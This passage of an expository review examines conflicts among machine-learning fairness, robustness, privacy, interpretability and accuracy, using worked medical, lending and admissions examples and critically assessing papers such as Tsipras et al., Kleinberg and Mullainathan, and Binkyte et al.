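which rearranges to s₀ = p/(1 − p) × (1 − s₁). If the groups have different base rates, only s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0 satisfy the equation for both, and that is perfect prediction. Near misses do not help much, because a score that almost meets all three conditions requires almost perfect prediction or almost equal base rates. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, so a panel of doctors would face the same limits as a classifier.

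#### What breaks at a new hospital

Measures that are equal for women and men at one hospital can differ between them at another. Suppose half of the women and half of the men tested at the first hospital have pneumonia, and the classifier catches 80% of the ill and flags 20% of the well in each group. Every measure is then the same for both groups, including a PPV of 80%. At a second hospital, 20% of the women tested and 50% of the men tested are ill.

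Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, analyse this kind of change. They assume that ill women's X-rays look like those of ill women at the first hospital, and likewise for well women and for men. The classifier then makes errors at the same rates as before, so equalized odds still holds. But the PPV for women becomes

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5

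A flag is now right 50% of the time for women and 80% for men. The classifier also violates demographic parity, because it flags 32% of women and 50% of men. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful classifier can satisfy demographic parity at both hospitals only if the base rates of the two groups change in one exact proportion. The second hospital could make flags equally reliable again by using a different threshold for women, but this would change women's error rates and so violate equalized odds.

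Equalized odds is the safer choice if only base rates are likely to change. But hospitals also differ in their scanners and in how ill their patients are, so equal error rates may not transfer from one hospital to another, as Yang and colleagues found.

The same distinction applies to training methods that hide a patient's group from a network's internal representation. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) proves that the group stays hidden when base rates change if the method hides it separately among the ill and among the well, but not if the method hides it only among all patients together. In the latter case, if illness becomes rarer among women, for example, fewer of their X-rays will produce representations typical of illness, so the representation starts to reveal sex again.

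### Uneven protection against attacks

Training a network on attacked images, the usual defence against adversarial examples, helps some classes much more than others. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs divided equally among ten classes. The table gives error rates for four of the classes.

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
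|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial training | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Adversarial training, images under attack | 82.7% | 66.4% | 34.3% | 40.8% |

Without the defence, the attack succeeded on every image. The defence cut errors under attack by 66 points for cars but only 17 for cats, which were already the hardest class to classify. It also raised errors on unaltered images by 4 points for cars and 24 for cats.

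#### Why the threshold moves

*Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tran, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) explains such effects, as Xu and colleagues do, with a simple model of two classes, one more spread out than the other. In an invented example, a blood test gives readings that average 0 for well patients, with a standard deviation of 1, and 4 for ill patients, with a standard deviation of 2. The two groups are the same size. A classifier flags readings above a threshold, and an attacker can shift any reading by up to 0.5.

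| Aim | Threshold | Errors, well | Errors, ill | Average error | Average error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average error | 1.66 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% | 15.1% |
| Equal error rates | 1.33 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 17.1% |
| Lowest error under attack | 1.92 | 2.8% | 14.9% | 8.8% | 14.6% |

The readings of well patients are tightly packed, so a small shift pushes more of them across the threshold. With the threshold at 1.66, the attack raises the error rate by 7.5 percentage points for well patients and 5.8 for ill ones. The best defence is to move the threshold away from the well patients' readings, but this adds errors for ill patients, who already had more. Equalising the errors requires moving the threshold the other way, in among the well patients' readings, where the attacker can push more of them across.

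Xu and colleagues prove that adversarial training raises the error of the harder class in this model. Tran and colleagues prove that, of all thresholds between the two averages, the one with equal error rates leaves people closest to the threshold on average. Their proof holds for limited ranges of spread and attack size. It also treats the classes as the protected groups, whereas a hospital comparing women with men has ill and well patients in both groups. Tran and colleagues found the same effect in experiments with image classifiers. In one example, a network trained to guess people's ages from photographs with equal accuracy across groups changed its answers under noise that did not change an ordinary network's answers.

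#### Is the gap a fair measure of harm?

The conflict between robustness and fairness can be reduced. Xu and colleagues gave struggling classes more weight in training and trained them against stronger attacks. On CIFAR-10, this cut the worst class's error under attack from 82.7% to 69.5%, while average error on unaltered images rose from 15.5% to 17.0%. On a dataset of house-number images, the method reduced both errors. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) also found that adversarial training seemed to widen the gaps between classes, but its simpler method, reweighting the classes, lowered overall accuracy or robustness.

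In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) examined 22 models trained to resist attacks, 17 of them on CIFAR-10. For each class, they calculated an average safety margin, a lower bound on how much an attacker has to alter an image to change the model's answer. Models with larger margins overall had larger gaps between their best and worst classes, which they interpret as a tension between robustness and fairness. The results for two of the models cast doubt on this interpretation.

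| | Augustin2020 | Wu2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Average margin | 0.488 | 0.105 |
| Gap between best and worst class | 0.435 | 0.111 |
| Margin of the worst class | 0.218 | 0.047 |
| Inequality relative to the average (Gini coefficient) | 0.142 | 0.194 |
| Accuracy under attack on a public benchmark | 72.9% | 73.7% |

Augustin2020's gap is four times as wide as the other model's, but its worst class has a margin more than four times as large. Its margins are also more equal relative to their average, and by this measure models with larger margins are generally fairer. The two models are almost equally accurate under real attacks, so the difference in margins probably reflects the confidence of their scores more than their resistance to attack. Choosing a model by its gap alone could mean picking one that protects every class badly.

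Most of this evidence concerns object classes such as cats and cars. Xu and colleagues warn that a face recognition system could protect some ethnic groups less well for the same reason, but gaps between object classes do not show how large that effect would be.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training roughly doubled the average error on unaltered photographs, from about 7% to 15.5%. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that for some tasks a cost like this is unavoidable. They constructed a task in which the label y is +1 or −1 and the features are of two kinds:

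- One strong feature equals y with probability q, say 95%.
- A large number d of faint features each average ηy, with a standard deviation of 1. With η = 3/√d, each says almost nothing alone.

A classifier that averages the faint features is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 2η turns their averages from ηy to −ηy, and the classifier is then right only 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because so small a shift cannot turn +1 into −1. More generally, any classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − δ has an accuracy under attack of at most

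q/(1 − q) × δ

With q at 95%, a classifier that is 99% accurate can be right at most 19% of the time under attack.

The proof does not show whether real photographs resemble this task. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between images of different classes in several standard collections. The images were far enough apart that a typical attack could not turn an image of one class into an image of another, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust should exist. Yang and colleagues blamed training methods for the lack of one. Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) showed that adding unlabelled data to training can improve both accuracy and robustness.

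Later results partly support this more hopeful view. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network that classified about 94% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 74% of attacked ones correctly, up from about 85% and 44% for the network that Xu and colleagues trained in 2020. Ordinary networks, however, were by then close to 100% on unaltered images. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated that people get only about 90% of attacked images right, because some attacks change what the picture shows. Accuracy on unaltered images drops mainly when a developer switches from ordinary to adversarial training. Shah and colleagues note that among adversarially trained models, the more robust ones tend to be more accurate as well.

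### Simple rules and unequal explanations

An interpretable model often has to leave information out, and Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan (2019) proved in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that this can hurt a disadvantaged group. In their framework, a simple rule treats people with different prospects alike by putting them in one category. Suppose a college considers only whether applicants passed an entrance exam and ignores their references. Among those who passed, 90% of applicants with strong references would graduate, compared with 50% of those with weak references, regardless of group.

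| Passed the exam | Strong references | Weak references |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group | 40 | 10 |
| Disadvantaged group | 20 | 30 |

Under the simple rule, all 100 applicants look the same, so the college fills its 50 places by lottery. The next table compares the lottery with three other methods.

| Rule | Expected graduates | Disadvantaged students admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery among all 100 | 37 | 25 |
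| Disadvantaged applicants with strong references first, then a lottery | 39 | about 31 |
| Advantaged applicants only | 41 | 0 |
| Lottery among those with strong references | 45 | about 17 |

The second rule is more complicated than the plain lottery, but it is also more efficient and more equitable. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simple rule, as they define simplicity, has a more complex alternative that is better in both respects.

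The other result is that simplifying a decision rule can create a reason to discriminate. A college that reads references learns nothing more from an applicant's group. If it ignores references to simplify its rule, it can raise its graduation rate by admitting only advantaged applicants, because 82% of them would graduate, compared with 66% of the others.

The theorem guarantees only that some complex rule is better on both counts. The most accurate rule may not be, and in the example it admits fewer disadvantaged students than the plain lottery does. The better rule in the example also treats applicants differently by group, which the law may forbid. The proof covers only simple rules, meaning those that sort people into broad categories, such as short decision trees. The additive model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to pneumonia patients used 46 features and is not obviously simple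 in this sense.

#### Worse explanations for some groups

Post-hoc explanations may match the model better for some groups than for others. One measure of this match is fidelity, the share of cases in which the simple model behind an explanation gives the same output as the model it explains. If fidelity were 95% for men and 85% for women, a doctor who used the explanations to catch mistakes would be misled more often about women, even if the model's own predictions were equally accurate for both.

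In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022), Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues compared the fidelity of explanations between groups, using data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and criminal justice. Fidelity differed significantly between groups across two kinds of model and four explanation methods. Training the explanations with methods from robustness research narrowed the gaps in some settings. These experimental results concern particular methods, and they give developers more reason to report fidelity by group than to withhold explanations.

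Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that a model can be fair in its decisions and unfair in its reasons. In their example, two loan applicants differ only in their group, and the lender approves both. But the model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. They would require explanations E to have the same distribution for people with the same relevant features x:

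P(E | x, group a) = P(E | x, group b)

Equal approval rates would not reveal the difference, which could matter once both applicants took on more debt. But different explanations do not prove that the model uses different logic for each group, since the explanation method may be less accurate for one group. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that post-hoc methods cannot be used to certify this kind of fairness.

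### Does an interpretable model cost accuracy?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin calls the idea of a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. One example is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and number of previous offences, that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

The main argument for this view is that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. It is closely related to underspecification, but here it helps the developer, because one of those models may be simple. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, say the question is then which accurate model to choose.

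Finding a simple model can take a lot of computation. With 30 features there are 2³⁰ possible subsets, over a billion, and no known method is fast in every case. But Vidal and Ferry report that leading software for such problems has become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly through better hardware. Specialised methods can now search for small linear models among up to 100,000 features.

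Comparisons of models support Rudin best on tabular data. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Sven Kruschel and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning methods on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. On the pneumonia data, too, the readable model performed slightly better than the random forest. The evidence from text is less favourable to Rudin. When Pranjal Atrey and colleagues (2025) predicted ratings from written reviews, performance generally improved as interpretability fell, with some exceptions. No readable model can do what a general-purpose language model does.

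Rudin denies only that a trade-off is necessary, so results like those on reviews do not refute her claim, though they do limit how often a developer can act on it. Her claim is also compatible with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem, because leaving out a feature does harm only if the feature helps to predict the outcome, as the references that the college ignored would have.

When accuracy and explainability conflict, people's preferences depend on the decision. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues (2021) convened two citizens' juries in Britain. The jurors preferred accuracy to explanations in medical cases, but gave explanations at least equal weight in recruitment and criminal justice.

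### Harm in every pair

In *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, the revised version of his review, Cresswell (2025) considers every pairing of fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification. He finds that in all ten pairs, methods for improving one goal can harm the other. In nine pairs the harm can go both ways. In the tenth, explainability methods can harm fairness, but he lists no way in which fairness methods damage explanations.

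Making a model more robust can help or hurt its explainability. Adversarial training often makes the features an image classifier relies on easier for people to interpret, but on other kinds of data it can make explanations less faithful. An attacker can also alter an input so that the explanation changes completely while the model's answer stays the same.

Cresswell's main example involves privacy. To stop a model from memorising individuals, developers can limit how strongly each training example influences it and then add random noise. If an example would push the parameters by an amount g, a limit of C reduces the push to

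g × min(1, C/|g|)

Suppose each training example's influence on the model is limited to 1. A typical example from a well-represented group has an influence of 0.8, which stays the same, while one from a group the model serves badly has an influence of 4, which is cut to 1. The second example's influence falls from five times the first's to 1.25 times, so the model learns less from the group it serves badly.

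In Cresswell's example of a fictional bank, one team approves a credit card model as fair, and another then asks for better privacy. The developers retrain the model to improve privacy, but nobody repeats the fairness test, and the new version disadvantages women. Cresswell recommends measuring every relevant goal again after each change, which would have caught the problem even if nobody had predicted it.

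The review is good evidence that side effects are common, but not that the goals are opposed. Cresswell deliberately selected harmful interactions and left out helpful ones, such as the repaired classifier of professors and nurses that became both fairer and more robust. Most of his examples also involve particular techniques. A bank might avoid the problem by protecting privacy another way, but no technique can get around Chouldechova's equation.

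### Do the conflicts come from ignoring causes?

*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) explains these conflicts by treating each goal as a requirement that a model stay stable under a certain kind of change. Fairness requires the model to stay stable when a patient's sex or age group changes, robustness when the hospital changes, and privacy when one person's record is removed from the training data. Explainability requires it to ignore irrelevant changes and respond predictably to relevant ones. But training for accuracy rewards any pattern that helps on the training data, including patterns that another goal requires the model to ignore.

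Their remedy is a causal model, a diagram of which factors influence which. A developer could use it to block only the unacceptable influences, where cruder methods suppress everything linked to a patient's group. To illustrate this, they simulated 6,000 patients at three hospitals and predicted who would be readmitted within 30 days:

- Age affects laboratory results, which affect readmission. The researchers count this as a legitimate medical influence.
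- Age also affects readmission directly and through the type of insurance. They count both as unfair.
- Each hospital's policies really do affect readmission.
- Each hospital also leaves its own artefacts in the data, which have no effect on readmission.

The study compared five methods. An ordinary model used age, laboratory results, insurance and the artefacts. A privacy method added noise to all of these inputs, and a fairness method dropped age and penalised differences in predictions between age groups. The causal model used only laboratory results and the identity of the hospital. A partly causal method trained on altered records in which patients had different insurance, and on data from four extra simulated hospitals.

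The causal model came first on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability, and the partly causal method came first on robustness at a hospital whose data was left out of training. The other three methods did well on one or two measures at most.

#### How much does the simulation prove?

Several of these better results follow from how Binkyte and colleagues set up the comparison. They measured fairness as how much a prediction changes when the patient's insurance changes, so a model that never sees insurance must get a perfect score. They measured explainability as the share of the variation in predictions due to laboratory results and hospital, which they acknowledge is 100% for a model that uses only those inputs. The privacy test asked whether an attacker who already knew the laboratory results could work out a patient's insurance from the predictions. The causal model's predictions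 would give that attacker new information only about the hospital, which is unrelated to insurance in this simulation.

The accuracy result is more interesting, because giving a model less information normally makes it less accurate. But only the causal model received the hospital's identity directly. The others had to infer it from the artefacts, if they could. Insurance and age affect readmission in the simulation, so a model given the hospital as well as insurance and age could be more accurate than the causal one. Binkyte and colleagues did not include such a model, which would show how much accuracy is lost by making the model fair. They reply that a developer knows to include the hospital because of the causal diagram. That may be so, but a developer could also include it without a diagram.

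The robustness result also weakens the case for causal diagrams. The partly causal method beat the full causal model at the unfamiliar hospital, and the researchers attribute its advantage to training across more hospitals. That method treated hospitals as the groups in group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues had tested on waterbirds.

Binkyte and colleagues call the simulation a proof of concept and say they tested only one diagram, which they knew to be correct. A real hospital would have to work out its own diagram, and a mistake in it could block a useful influence or leave a harmful one in place. They also accept that some conflicts have no technical solution, because people can agree that age affects readmission through insurance and still disagree about whether a model may use that effect.

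Their account diagnoses conflicts more convincingly than it resolves them. It explains why equalized odds still held after the move to the second hospital while equally reliable flags did not, since the two criteria require stability under different changes. A causal diagram might even show why fewer of the women than of the men the hospital tests are ill. But with those base rates, the hospital would still have to choose between flags that are equally reliable for women and men and errors that are equally common for both.
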